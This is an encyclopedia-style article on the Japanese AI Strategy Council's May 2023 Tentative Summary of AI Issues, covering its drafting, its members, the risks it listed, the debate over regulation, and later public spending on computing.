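# Japan's Tentative Summary of AI Issues (AI Strategy Council, May 2023)

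## How the council came to write the summary, November 2022 to May 2023

The AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel of eight outside experts advising the Japanese government, issued the Tentative Summary of AI Issues (*AIに関する暫定的な論点整理*) on 26 May 2023. The 17-page policy paper deals mainly with generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video. It covers the risks the members saw in the technology, ways to spread its use, and what the government should do so that Japanese companies and researchers could build their own systems.

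The paper is advice, not a law or a cabinet decision, and the OECD's database of national AI policies lists it as non-binding (*Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, 2025). On its second page, the council members state that they wrote as experts about the situation at the end of May 2023, and that they hoped to inform officials and contribute to wider public discussion. According to the AI Strategic Council's *Overviews of Interim Report* (official translations vary between "Strategy" and "Strategic"), the government set up the council under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of all cabinet ministers chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. The official English version, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, is a provisional translation of the abstract alone, so quotations below from the body of the paper are translated from the Japanese.

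### Earlier policy and the arrival of ChatGPT

Japan already had an AI policy in 2023, and the council kept it in force. One part was the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government finalised in March 2019. The Cabinet Office summarises their philosophy in three values: human dignity, the freedom of people from diverse backgrounds to pursue different kinds of happiness, and sustainability. Seven principles sit under these values, covering human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The other part was AI Strategy 2022, which CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates to April 2022. It covered responses to imminent crises and the practical use of AI across society.

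Almost all of this was soft law (guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments) rather than hard law (binding statutes). Arisa Ema, a council member who studies technology governance, drew up a timeline of the field for the meeting of 26 May, *今後の議論の方向性案* (2023) ("Proposed directions for future discussion"), and underlined the hard law in it. Every Japanese entry from 2016 to 2021 is a set of principles or guidelines. The moves towards binding rules came from abroad, with the European Commission's AI bill of 2021 and the Council of Europe's first draft of an AI treaty in 2022.

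At the end of November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The council wrote that the chatbot's popularity began in a way nobody in the world had expected. The members gave two reasons for returning to questions the government had settled only a few years before. Generative AI made it so easy to produce natural text, images and speech that anyone could now create material to deceive others, and its use was growing explosively around the world.

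The experts who prepared the 2019 principles had already discussed some of the risks, including plausible falsehoods, fraud with synthetic images and voices, and a gap between people who could use AI and those who could not. But the existing guidelines did not fit the new kind of system. One member explained on 26 May that the guidelines' drafters had been thinking of AI that recognises or predicts things, and had therefore stressed fairness, privacy and human supervision. A system that holds a conversation also raises concerns about emotional manipulation and dependence on machines.

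### The ruling party and the officials move first

Politicians took up AI policy before the council existed. In April 2023 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) issued a white paper on AI. The team called for a new national AI strategy, stronger domestic foundations for AI development, wider use in government and business, and a new approach to regulation, according to the party's summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023). It also wrote that it was time to reconsider Japan's distance from Western regulation, without specifying in that sentence whether Japan should move closer or further away. The team probably meant that Japan's lighter approach might need tightening, because the sentence follows a list of dangers, such as convincing falsehoods from language models and the spread of sophisticated fakes, under a heading about rule-making in Europe and the United States.

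The white paper's opening pages cite two future members of the council. Yutaka Matsuo, who would chair the council, is quoted on the likely effect of AI on nearly all white-collar work. Hiroaki Kitano compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. A member made the same comparison at the council's first meeting, and the introduction to the Tentative Summary mentions both the engine and the internet. Unlike the party, the council did not call for a new strategy to replace the old one.

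Officials began their part of the work on 24 April, when the AI Strategy Team met for 25 minutes under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The team's minutes (2023) list officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the government's cybersecurity centre, the ministries for communications, education and industry, and the Personal Information Protection Commission. They discussed what civil servants should watch for when using ChatGPT, which ministries had uses in mind, and how preparations for the G7 were going. Japan held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in 2023.

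At the end of April the G7's digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI. On 8 May the team heard a report on the ministers' meeting, and its minutes of that day (2023) show that the education ministry explained how it planned to approach AI in schools. The team had met twice before the council first met, although Kishida later described it as a body under the council.

### The eight members

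Membership did not change between the council's first meeting and the publication of the paper.

| Member | Post in May 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo (chair) | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | AI research |
| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Ethics and governance |
| Jun Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Law |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor of engineering, University of Tokyo | Engineering and AI research |
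| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief executive, Sony Research | Corporate research |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Publishing |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Cloud computing |
| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, International University of Japan | Misinformation |

Three of the eight members worked at the same university, and three ran companies. None came from a trade union, a consumer organisation, a school, a local authority or an association of artists and writers, although the paper covered unemployment, personal data, homework and copyright. Sadoshima, a publisher, came closest to representing creators. Tanaka's company sold computing capacity, which the members later urged the government to support with public money. He brought knowledge that the panel needed, but he also came from an industry that stood to gain from that support.

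The government later took advice from a slightly wider group. The council's minutes of December 2024 (2024) list a separate study group on AI legislation, which included a representative of an association of consumer advisers. The original eight stayed on, and all of them attended a November 2025 meeting of the government's larger expert panel on AI strategy (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2025), with Matsuo still as chair.

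### The first meeting and the Hiroshima summit

The council first met on 11 May 2023 at the prime minister's office, from 9:30 to 10:10. Murai presented a Cabinet Office paper, *AIを巡る主な論点* ("Main issues concerning AI"), which grouped the issues under the use of AI, concerns and risks, and development. Many of its points are questions, including whether Japan was behind in using or developing AI, what it should strengthen if it was behind in development, and how it should deal with invasions of privacy, leaks of secrets, false information and threats to intellectual property.

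The members then spoke in turn, and the council's minutes (2023) give their remarks without names. Several touched on whether Japan needed hard law, and others on the country's weakness in computing and its payments to foreign suppliers. Because time was short, the ministers' statements were circulated on paper.

Closing the meeting, Kishida said that AI could benefit the economy and society but also carried risks. The Japan Times reported his view that Japan, as that year's G7 president, had to take the lead on it. He told the AI Strategy Team to speed up its work across the ministries. He also said he wanted the council's discussions and results to shape international rule-making and two government policy documents, the Integrated Innovation Strategy and the annual guidelines on economic and fiscal policy, known as the *honebuto*. Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), reported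 that the *honebuto* was due in June, which left the council only a few weeks.

According to the team's minutes (2023), officials discussed how to put together the council's summary four days later, on 15 May, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained its position on AI and copyright.

The G7 leaders then met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and adopted as their common goal "trustworthy AI, in line with our shared democratic values". They also launched the Hiroshima AI Process, under which ministers were to begin talks on generative AI promptly and report before the end of the year. Komiya (2023) reported for Reuters, in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, that officials would hold their first working meeting on 30 May. The process led to a policy framework that the G7 approved in December 2023, according to *AI戦略の課題と対応* (2024), the council's review of its first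 year.

The summit gave the council a second deadline and much of its material. On 22 May the foreign ministry briefed the AI Strategy Team on the results, and the team's minutes (2023) show that officials resumed preparing the summary at the same session. The finished summary lists Japan's leadership in international rule-making first among its basic ideas.

### 26 May

The second meeting opened in Tokyo at 17:00 on 26 May. According to the council's minutes (2023), three ministers attended: Sanae Takaichi for science and technology, Taro Kono for digital affairs and Takeaki Matsumoto for communications. The education and industry ministries sent deputies. The three ministers spoke first, and Takaichi promised to write the results into the government's policy documents. Matsumoto told the members that their discussions would matter greatly to Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process,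 which would hold its first working meeting four days later.

Matsuo explained that the draft was based on the members' own opinions and concerns. Murai then presented it, and the members commented in turn in front of the ministers. Six members had brought their own papers. Kitano was absent from this part.

The open session ended at 18:00. At 18:20 the members, now including Kitano, began a second session without ministers or Murai and worked until 20:20 on the wording of the draft and its abstract. They revised both and adopted the agreed version as final. The council had met for a total of three hours and 40 minutes over 15 days, in one session on 11 May and two on 26 May.

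The minutes do not record what the members changed in those last two hours, though one remark may point to a change. During the open session, a member cited the phrase "semiconductors for AI" from the draft and suggested that using AI to design semiconductors was more promising. The final text contains neither the phrase nor the suggestion, and refers to energy-saving semiconductors. The wording may have been revised that evening, or the member may have been quoting loosely.

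It is also unclear how much of the paper was the experts' own work. They say they compiled it after intensive discussions with the AI Strategy Team, and officials had twice discussed its preparation without them. Some passages read like ministry reports, such as one describing workshops on generative AI that the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs were planning for civil servants.

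Other passages clearly come from the members. On 11 May one of them called a simple choice between hard law and soft law unproductive, and the paper warns against the same choice. Another complained that AI had "democratised" the manipulation of opinion, and the paper uses the same word. Most likely, officials helped to assemble the text from the members' remarks and the ministries' plans, and the members had the final say over it.

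The council acknowledged the summary's limits, writing that the field was so new that nobody, expert or official, knew more about it than anyone else. It also asked the government to listen to the public and to businesses before turning the summary into policy. On 29 May the Cabinet Office reported the outcome to the AI Strategy Team, which then discussed what to do next, according to its minutes (2023).

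### How the paper is arranged

The Tentative Summary has three chapters and an annex. In the introduction, the council describes what generative AI might do for Japan and argues that the country is well placed to benefit, partly because its workforce is shrinking and partly because a public raised on friendly fictional robots such as Doraemon and Astro Boy thinks well of such machines. The short second chapter sets out the basic ideas that Japan should lead in international rule-making, that wider use of AI depends on attention to its risks, and that the response should be quick, flexible and involve many parties.

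The third chapter, which takes up most of the paper, covers risks, then the use of AI, then Japan's capacity to develop it, and finally a few other matters such as national security and the organisation of government. The Cabinet Office paper of 11 May had put use first. The members moved risks to the front because they thought the government had its largest role there, and because they thought developers, too, would work more freely once those questions were answered. Their list of seven risks includes unemployment, which the Cabinet Office paper had not mentioned.

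The annex is a single page on debates abroad. It covers the United States, Britain, the European Union, Italy, Germany, France and China, as well as the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Several entries pair a restrictive step with an objection to it. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and the country's deputy prime minister called the order excessive. The EU's member states had amended the Commission's AI bill in 2022 to give more weight to innovation, while a committee of the European Parliament voted in May 2023 to make it stricter. The members drew on this page to claim that opinion was divided in every country, and that some people in Europe and America, too, wanted to rely on existing law wherever it was enough.

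## The risks it listed and how it proposed to govern them

The council members used the word "guardrails" for measures that would reduce the risks of generative AI and so encourage its use. Iino (2024), an economy ministry official, quoted the word in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* when presenting the background to the AI Guidelines for Business.

### The procedure

The Tentative Summary assigns the work in this order:

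1. AI developers, service providers and users assess their own risks and govern themselves, by following laws and guidelines and by using technical safeguards. If necessary, they and the government agree on a wider framework.
2. Where a risk has begun to appear and existing laws, guidelines and enforcement bodies can deal with it, the government acts at once, for example by making sure that people know the rules.
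3. Where existing law may fall short, the government considers new measures and looks at what other countries are doing.
4. For risks that may arise later, the government keeps watch with the help of experts and takes part in international discussions.

The members named no body to decide when existing law had fallen short, and they were inconsistent about the threshold for new measures. In the chapter on basic ideas, they wrote that the government should consider new measures if existing rules cannot handle a problem. In the chapter on risks, they wrote that it should do so if the rules may not handle the problem fully. The looser wording would let officials begin work when they suspect the rules are inadequate, without waiting for them to fail.

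The Tentative Summary says that when the government introduces any new measure, it should avoid excessive regulation, help businesses predict how it will treat them, and leave room for change. The government should not reduce the matter to a choice between hard law and soft law, and it should address the most urgent and important risks first.

The members also wanted to use new technology to solve the problems that new technology causes. They cited filters for harmful web pages, software that blocks junk mail, and driver-assistance systems in cars. They hoped for AI that deletes unsuitable AI output and for ways to rate content by its origin. Driver assistance is an awkward example because cars were already governed by licences, traffic law and vehicle inspections when it was introduced.

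### Transparency

Before turning to particular risks, the members asked for more openness about what data AI systems learn from, how developers prepare that data, and how the systems compose their answers. Buyers could then choose a system that suited the job, and faults would be easier to deal with. The members also raised reliability, meaning whether a system gives wrong answers or leaks secrets that users type into it.

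The council's members made only a mild request of companies. The English abstract says developers and providers "are required to proactively disclose information", but in the full Japanese text the members wrote only that they would like to ask for active disclosure under current laws and guidelines. They suggested that the government consider approaching the main AI companies directly and revising older guidelines, such as the communications ministry's for AI service providers and business users and the economy ministry's for companies that develop and operate AI. They listed third-party certification and audits as models to consult for this revision, but did not say who would carry out an audit or against what standard.

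In his paper for the 26 May meeting, Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the council, cautioned that publishing an algorithm can expose trade secrets and help people misuse the system, so the right amount of openness depends on the setting. According to the minutes, a member pointed to Japan's law on digital platforms, which requires a limited group of companies to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, but doubted that a list of main factors would reveal much about an AI system.

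### The seven risks

**Confidential and personal information.** People reveal more to the company behind a chatbot when they type full sentences than they would by typing keywords into a search engine. The company could store these conversations without users noticing and use them to infer tastes and target advertising. Even a system trained only on web pages can pick up details of people's careers and hobbies, and may then profile them or produce unsuitable statements about them.

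The members cited no statute for this risk. They asked developers and providers to disclose how they handle data, but acknowledged that it may be hard in practice to check whether companies strictly keep their promises. They mainly left users to judge whether a provider deserves trust, though they wanted the government, as a user itself, to check too. In his paper, Okada went further into the law, asking whether the privacy rules had become too rigid, for instance by requiring a person's consent in the same way whenever a company passes personal data to a third party.

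**Crime.** Generative AI makes it easy to produce convincing voices, images and text, and the members expected criminals to use them in *ore-ore* ("it's me") fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative who needs money. They also worried that people would use AI to get instructions for making weapons and drugs. Search engines can also find such instructions, but ordinary people can get them more easily from an AI system, and removing them is harder. The members thought the authorities could rely for now on the Penal Code's articles on fraud (246) and computer fraud (246-2), the law against unauthorised computer access, and the laws on weapons and drugs.

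In a hypothetical case, a caller copies a young man's voice from an online video and uses it to persuade his grandmother to send money. Under the procedure, the company that supplies the voice software should already have assessed this danger, and public education should have made the grandmother more wary.

If the call succeeds anyway, the council would rely on Article 246, which Japanese Law Translation's *Penal Code* (1907) lists with the other fraud offences. The software makes the lie more convincing, but the crime is still fraud, so the police need no new offence. The government must enforce the article and warn the public. If the police could not trace such callers, or if suppliers did nothing to prevent misuse, officials would look at how other countries had handled these problems. Experts would also watch for new forms of the fraud, such as software that conducts the whole call.

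**Disinformation.** In the week of the council's second meeting, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed down share prices. According to Shinichi Yamaguchi's slides for the meeting, an account posing as the news agency Bloomberg posted the picture, and a major Indian television channel reported it as true. In Japan, someone had posted AI-made pictures of flooding in Shizuoka in 2022.

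The members also worried about organised campaigns. They wrote that people abroad had already used fake images, and large numbers of social media accounts with AI-made profiles, to manipulate opinion. In Japan, they feared unfair effects on elections and on the image of particular parties, as well as mistakes by news organisations.

The members cited the Penal Code's articles on defamation (230), damaging someone's credit or obstructing business by deception (233), and obstructing business by force (234). These cover only part of the problem because they mainly protect reputations and businesses. A thousand fake accounts praising one party may mislead voters without defaming anybody or obstructing any business. The members cited no election law, although elections were their main example of the danger in Japan. They wrote that if existing rules proved insufficient, the government should consider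 further measures, taking other countries' responses into account.

Most of their other proposals were technical: software that recognises AI-made content, systems that stop deepfakes from circulating, and research on both. Yamaguchi thought people's own judgment was no longer enough to deal with the problem, and wanted detection tools that anyone could use, especially fact-checkers and news organisations.

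The final text omits two ideas raised at the meeting. Sanae Takaichi, the science and technology minister, said she had heard that in Taiwan the government, companies and experts had a system for correcting fake news within two hours. Yamaguchi raised the possibility of special rules during disasters and elections, but urged caution. Either idea would have let the government act while a false story was spreading, whereas prosecution comes afterward.

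**Cyberattacks.** AI could help attackers write emails that security software fails to catch, plan attacks on people and companies, and impersonate humans. Attackers may also target AI systems. The council's members cited no law on these risks, but suggested that the government collect and publicise information on types of attack, and that defenders use AI too.

**Education.** Pupils may hand in homework written by AI, which makes fair marking difficult, and may become less creative if they rely on it for essays. But teachers could use it to adapt lessons to each pupil, produce tests and reduce their own workload. The education ministry was already planning to issue guidelines before the summer, and its deputy minister told the council that officials were asking experts about age limits, personal data and when schools should allow or forbid its use. The members added that the government should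 review what schools taught about AI.

**Copyright.** The members feared that AI would produce works similar to existing ones, and in such numbers that individual creators could not pursue every dispute. They asked the government first to explain current copyright law carefully. They then left three questions for officials to sort out with experts:

- When does AI output count as a copyrighted work?
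- When does using that output infringe someone else's copyright?
- When does using works as training data unreasonably harm the interests of their owners?

The question about training data concerns Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the paper does not name. According to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, a journal article, Japan introduced the provision in 2018 after discussions that began in 2007, and it took effect in 2019. In Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), the provision allows people to use a work, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example. A company that copies a million drawings to extract statistical patterns generally needs no permission, even if it does so for profit.

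The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The Agency for Cultural Affairs' one-page summary for the AI Strategy Team gives the example of copying a database for AI training when its owner sells it for data analysis. The agency also warned that the exception does not cover copying landscape photographs partly so that viewers can recognise their essential features in a new computer-generated film.

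Different rules apply when a user publishes or sells what a system has produced. The agency would then apply the ordinary test for infringement. The new work must be similar to the old one in its creative expression, and its maker must have relied on the old one. Keiko Momii, the head of the agency's copyright division, explained in October 2023 that courts require both. Copyright does not protect ideas or styles.

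Suppose an illustrator finds that a stranger is selling an AI-made picture that resembles one of hers. If only the style is similar, she has no copyright claim. If the picture reproduces her particular expression, she must also prove reliance on her work, which is difficult if the seller had never seen it but the AI system had trained on it. Existing law clearly covers the cloned-voice fraud, but it was unsettled on this question, so the government could not resolve the matter by publicising the rules. The copyright division's outline of December 2023 still listed this situation as a point for discussion, along with whether the company behind the system might be liable.

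The council members mostly approved of the law. According to the minutes, one member thought it struck a good balance between AI innovation and creators' rights. The same member feared that if Japanese developers were too considerate towards the country's artists, foreign companies would train on Japanese works first and take over Japan's lead in creative industries.

Okada, too, thought the law reasonable in principle, but he questioned its results. Japan had a reputation as a "machine learning paradise", and he asked whether the law had mainly helped foreign AI companies while Japan's own AI industry lagged and its creative industries suffered. He was willing to discuss a system for paying rights holders, though he doubted whether it belonged in copyright law. The final paper does not mention such payments.

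**Unemployment.** People had long expected AI to replace workers in inspection, screening and surveys. Generative AI extended this worry to writing, illustration and professions with high barriers to entry. The council's members asked the government to gather research on employment and respond if necessary, and to consider retraining and easier movement between jobs. They proposed no financial support for people who lose their work.

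Only the entries on crime and disinformation cite specific articles of law. The council's principle was to use existing law first, but for most of the risks it did not show which laws would apply or to what extent.

### The argument over regulation

The paper does not choose between hard and soft law, which reflects a difference of opinion among the members. According to the minutes of the first meeting, on 11 May, one member argued that binding rules need not hold back innovation, and that sensible rules against serious threats to human rights, security or democracy could help companies by making clear what was expected of them. The speaker was probably Okada, because his paper for the second meeting makes nearly the same argument.

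The speaker did not think legislation would solve everything. According to the same minutes, Japanese law tends to define its scope in detail and then fall behind as technology changes. He expected more rules that state a principle and leave companies to work out how to meet it.

Another member preferred soft law wherever possible and wanted to draw on the work of international standards bodies. A third described a recent World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI where some participants had called for a safety procedure before release, similar to the approval of medicines. The council did not take up that proposal.

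Yamaguchi opposed starting with strong regulation. In his slides he argued that measures such as bans would discourage good uses without stopping bad ones, and would push the problems to places where they were harder to see. He also called for strict enforcement of existing law, which he expected to deter malicious users. His argument is persuasive against a ban on software that anyone can download and run in private, but weaker against requiring a few large, well-known companies to test or document their systems, since they cannot easily operate out of sight.

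Voluntary measures need something to make companies' promises effective, a weakness that members discussed on 26 May. Okada's list of points to consider included enforcement against foreign companies, which mattered to Japan because its people were using systems such as ChatGPT. The final paper does not discuss how to enforce rules abroad.

Labelling AI-made content raised the same difficulty. Yamaguchi wanted online platforms to develop detection tools and label content. Okada doubted that a duty to mark work as "made with AI" could be enforced, because unmarked work is hard to detect and the duty might lead people to hide their use of AI. He added that human and machine work might eventually become too mixed to separate. The council asked for better detection software and did not propose compulsory labels.

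### What the list leaves out

The members wrote that they had listed a broad range of the risks conceivable at the time, but they did not mention the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. The closest they came was the annex's entry on the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The entry records the letter's argument that developers should build more powerful systems only when confident that they can manage the risks, and the fact that well-known AI researchers had signed the letter. The members did not say whether they agreed. Under their procedure, the government was to watch for future risks, but they did not name loss of control as one.

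The body of the paper has one sentence on bias, at the end of the entry on disinformation. In it, the members wrote that the world was paying attention to whether AI produces text and images skewed by gender, race or region, and that the issue needed watching. They proposed no action and did not discuss biased decisions about jobs or loans. The annex mentions a joint statement by four American agencies on unlawful bias and discrimination by AI. One reason the paper covers bias so briefly may be that Japan's earlier principles already covered fairness. That would not explain why the list omits emotional manipulation and dependence on machines, which Arisa Ema raised in her paper.

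The council also left out how to think about responsibility for the use of AI, a question the Cabinet Office had raised in its list of issues on 11 May. So the paper gives no guidance on whether the maker of a voice-cloning tool should share the blame for a fraud committed with it, or on who should compensate a patient harmed by a system's wrong answer.

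## The plan to promote AI use and build AI in Japan

The council members wanted Japan to use generative AI widely and to build some of it at home. They argued that Japan was suited to the technology and that holding back also carried risks.

### Why the members thought Japan suited generative AI

The Tentative Summary begins its argument by saying that Japan quickly mastered the combustion engine and built a leading car industry, but fell behind in the internet age because it decided too slowly and invested too little. It presents AI as a new opportunity after 30 years of missed growth.

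The Tentative Summary's best-supported premise is that Japan's workforce is shrinking, so each worker has to produce more to maintain output. This shows that Japan needs AI, but not that it will be good at adopting it.

The Council's members thought that manufacturers, banks and medical providers that had made poor use of digital technology could change all at once with AI. But whatever kept a company from digitising may also keep it from using AI. The ruling party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0") supports this doubt. It blames slow adoption by small businesses on executives who do not understand AI and a lack of skilled staff and money.

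The members contradicted themselves on research. In the introduction they called Japan's level in technology "extremely high". A few pages later they wrote that it was high in some fields, but that Japan had developed few large generative systems and was roughly level with countries other than the United States and China. According to the minutes of the first meeting, one member said that Japanese research and development lagged, and another said that Japan had little presence at international conferences. The more cautious version is probably closer to the truth, but the members cited no data for either.

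The claims about national character are unsupported. The members called Japan's friendly fictional robots an "intangible asset" but cited no survey of attitudes to real ones. They also reported an opinion that writing good instructions for AI suits Japanese people, and suggested that a talent for careful, detailed work could produce distinctive services. Their example was the city of Mitoyo, which had worked with a university laboratory on a multilingual AI guide to sorting rubbish. The guide is useful, but any city with complicated rubbish rules could build one.

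The members added that open development allowed anyone to enter the field, whatever their location or capital. Yet they later wrote that access to computing resources directly affects competitiveness, and that Japan was badly short of them. Both claims can be true, because a start-up can cheaply build an application on an existing model, while training a large model takes a lot of hardware.

### The risk of not using AI

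The members listed several dangers of Japan taking no part in AI development. One was that the country might struggle to understand the technology's risks. A member had argued on 11 May that rules based on watching a "black box" from outside could hold back technology and business. This member wanted Japan to build and study at least one model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

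Engineers who build a model learn how training data and tuning produce faults. They learn less about a foreign company's closed model, because they cannot see how that company trained it. A public laboratory could also gain much of this knowledge without producing a commercially successful product.

Another danger was the digital deficit, the amount by which Japan's payments abroad for digital services exceed its earnings from them. The members gave different figures at different times:

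| Where the figure appears | Deficit at the time | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A member on 11 May | 4.7 trillion yen (information-related trade) | Nearly 10 trillion yen (cloud services alone) |
| A member on 26 May | About 3 trillion yen (IT services) | About 8 trillion yen (mentioned in connection with government cloud services) |
| Tentative Summary | 4 trillion yen | None |

The labels suggest that the speakers, who are unnamed in the minutes, were counting different things. The paper gives no source for its own figure. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of Sakura Internet, made the same general argument in his slides for the second meeting. He predicted that growing use of foreign AI such as ChatGPT would widen the deficit, and concluded that Japan should develop and use its own AI.

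A company that pays 20 dollars a month for ChatGPT and saves several hours of work adds to the deficit but is still better off. The deficit figures therefore do not support one member's remark on 11 May that Japan becomes poorer the more it digitises. They are better evidence that much of the profit from digitisation goes abroad.

The remaining dangers were that foreign suppliers might cut off AI services, and that Japan's productivity would fall behind if its people and companies did not use AI. These dangers call for different policies. An American model can make a business more productive, but the business needs some domestic capacity or a choice of suppliers in case that model becomes unavailable. Promoting AI use can also widen the deficit until Japanese suppliers catch up, a conflict the Tentative Summary does not discuss.

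### Proposals on use

The members put shared data platforms first, because AI depends on the data it learns from. They wanted public and private bodies to connect their data, and thought generative AI could help because it is good at converting data between formats. They also asked the government to apply "Data Free Flow with Trust" to generative AI. This idea, which Japan had promoted internationally, is that data should cross borders freely as long as people can trust how others will protect it. For example, a maker of medical software could train it on scans from several countries if each country accepted the others' safeguards for patients. The members did not explain what the government should do to achieve this.

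The council also proposed revising the national standards for digital skills, helping start-ups find investment and guidance, and creating teaching material so that people of all ages could use AI sensibly. It wanted ministries to lead by example. Several were already running AI trials with public information, and the council hoped these would encourage local governments and companies to use AI too.

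### Proposals on development

The council wanted the state to supply the inputs and private companies to build the models. Its members wrote that conventional government programmes could not keep up with technology that changed so quickly and unpredictably, and that the state must not become a bottleneck. One member had warned on 11 May that if officials began planning and budgeting then, the field would have changed completely by the time work started a year or two later. The council called for quick, flexible and concentrated support to help developers first catch up with the best systems and then compete abroad.

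Computing resources were the most urgent input, followed by electricity. To address electricity needs, the members suggested using regional data centres and renewable energy and developing energy-saving semiconductors. They also asked for a system to give Japanese companies and researchers access to data held by public bodies, with due regard for copyright. National research institutes were to lead the collection of more material in Japanese.

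The members said that, as a condition of this help, the government should require developers to take more responsibility for dealing with risks, including by making their systems transparent and reliable and explaining how they had done so. This goes further than the voluntary disclosure they asked of the industry as a whole, since a state that pays for a project can write duties into the agreement. They did not specify the duties or a penalty for ignoring them.

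### Public money for computing

The industry ministry, METI, had begun some of the spending before the council met, so the council was supporting an existing policy. On 11 May the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told the members in writing that METI would use the previous year's supplementary budget to support companies and to expand ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research.

In September 2023 the science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the AI Strategy Council that ministries had requested more than 160 billion yen for AI in the next year's budget, 40% more than the year before. An economic package in November added money for computing, data and model development. According to the council's minutes from that month (2023), Hideki Murai, who led the AI Strategy Team, said the government had based its measures on the May paper.

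In *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), METI announced subsidies of up to 72.5 billion yen for companies that would rent out GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI:

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |

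METI gave security as its reason. Companies with a business base in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and the ministry feared that Japan might come to depend entirely on foreign services, even for critical information. The application form asked companies to show that they would have at least 100 users and charge less than the market price. Assessors would favour proposals that offered the most computing power for the longest time to developers of Japanese models.

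These terms applied to cloud companies, not to the developers covered by the council's condition on transparency. METI supported developers through a separate programme called GENIAC. In one round, the ministry offered each company up to 480 Nvidia H100 processors (60 servers with eight each) for about three months. In July 2024, it offered to cover computing fees and the cost of outsourced data preparation. Applicants could build a model from scratch, further train an existing model, including a foreign one, or fine-tune a Japanese one.

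This was close to what the council had asked for, since the state paid for inputs in short rounds and companies decided what to build. The funding did less to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers. Nvidia is American, and METI listed Microsoft's Azure as a supplier of the servers. Japanese data centres keep rental fees in the country but still have to import their most expensive parts.

### Sakura Internet

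Sakura could receive about 69% of the April 2024 subsidies. Tanaka was on the council both when it called for public spending on computing and when METI approved Sakura's award. His slides for the second meeting listed his role at Sakura and his position as head of the Japan Data Center Council, an industry body.

The subsidy scheme predates the council. METI's policy on cloud supply dates from January 2023, four months before the council first met, although the ministry revised it in February 2024. In a December 2023 notice, METI said it would choose recipients and set amounts after an open call and a review by a third-party committee. In its April announcement, METI defended the scheme as a whole but did not explain why each company received the amount it did.

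Sakura also obtained other public work. NETASSIST (2026), one of its business partners, reported that the government had conditionally selected Sakura in November 2023 as a supplier to Government Cloud, the shared system on which public bodies run their services. Sakura had to meet all the technical requirements by the end of March 2026, and says it won full approval that month, the first Japanese company to do so. The approval allows it to sell to the government alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NEDO, a state research-funding agency, also listed Sakura as leader of a 2025 project to test the safety of a Japanese medical language model, *日本語版医療特化型 LLM の社会実装に向けた安全性検証・実証*.

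The subsidies did not guarantee customers. Chayama (2026), in *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉*, reported for the business magazine Toyo Keizai that Sakura had fallen into a loss with GPUs idle, but that within a year all of them were in use. The shortage of 2023 had become a surplus, at least at this company, before demand returned. Some of the new demand came through GENIAC, another public programme. *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*, a Telecompaper report, says that the Tokyo developer Sakana AI chose Sakura's service for its work in GENIAC's fourth phase. In November 2026, according to Cloud Watch, Sakura and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries agreed to explore building modular AI data centres together.

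### Data and electricity

Work on data moved more slowly. In 2023 the communications ministry requested money for its research institute, NICT, to expand a collection of Japanese text and open it to developers. That November the Cabinet Office presented the council with an action plan for sharing government data. One member pointed out that some of the data was ready to use, but that the paperwork discouraged people from using it. The member suggested a simple online form.

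In May 2026 a bill to help developers use government data was still before parliament, according to the ruling party. The factory data needed to train robots was harder to collect than text for chatbots. The party found that this data was scattered among companies in different formats, and that worries about privacy and trade secrets discouraged sharing.

Electricity had become a larger concern. The party expected data centres, chip factories and self-driving vehicles to severely strain the power supply. Like the council, it wanted data centres spread around the country. But it called for a mix of nuclear, thermal and renewable power, while the council had named only renewables.

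### Use and Japanese models in 2026

Government use has advanced furthest. In September 2023 ministries widened the range of information that officials could use with generative AI. At a meeting that month, a council member complained that officials were still preparing the council's slides without it. By May 2026 the Digital Agency had built its own system, Gennai, and planned to open it to about 180,000 officials in the first half of the fiscal year. Gennai has a chat function and tools for administrative work. The agency has also begun testing Japanese models in Gennai on a domestic cloud, according to *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The agency wants models that fit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values.

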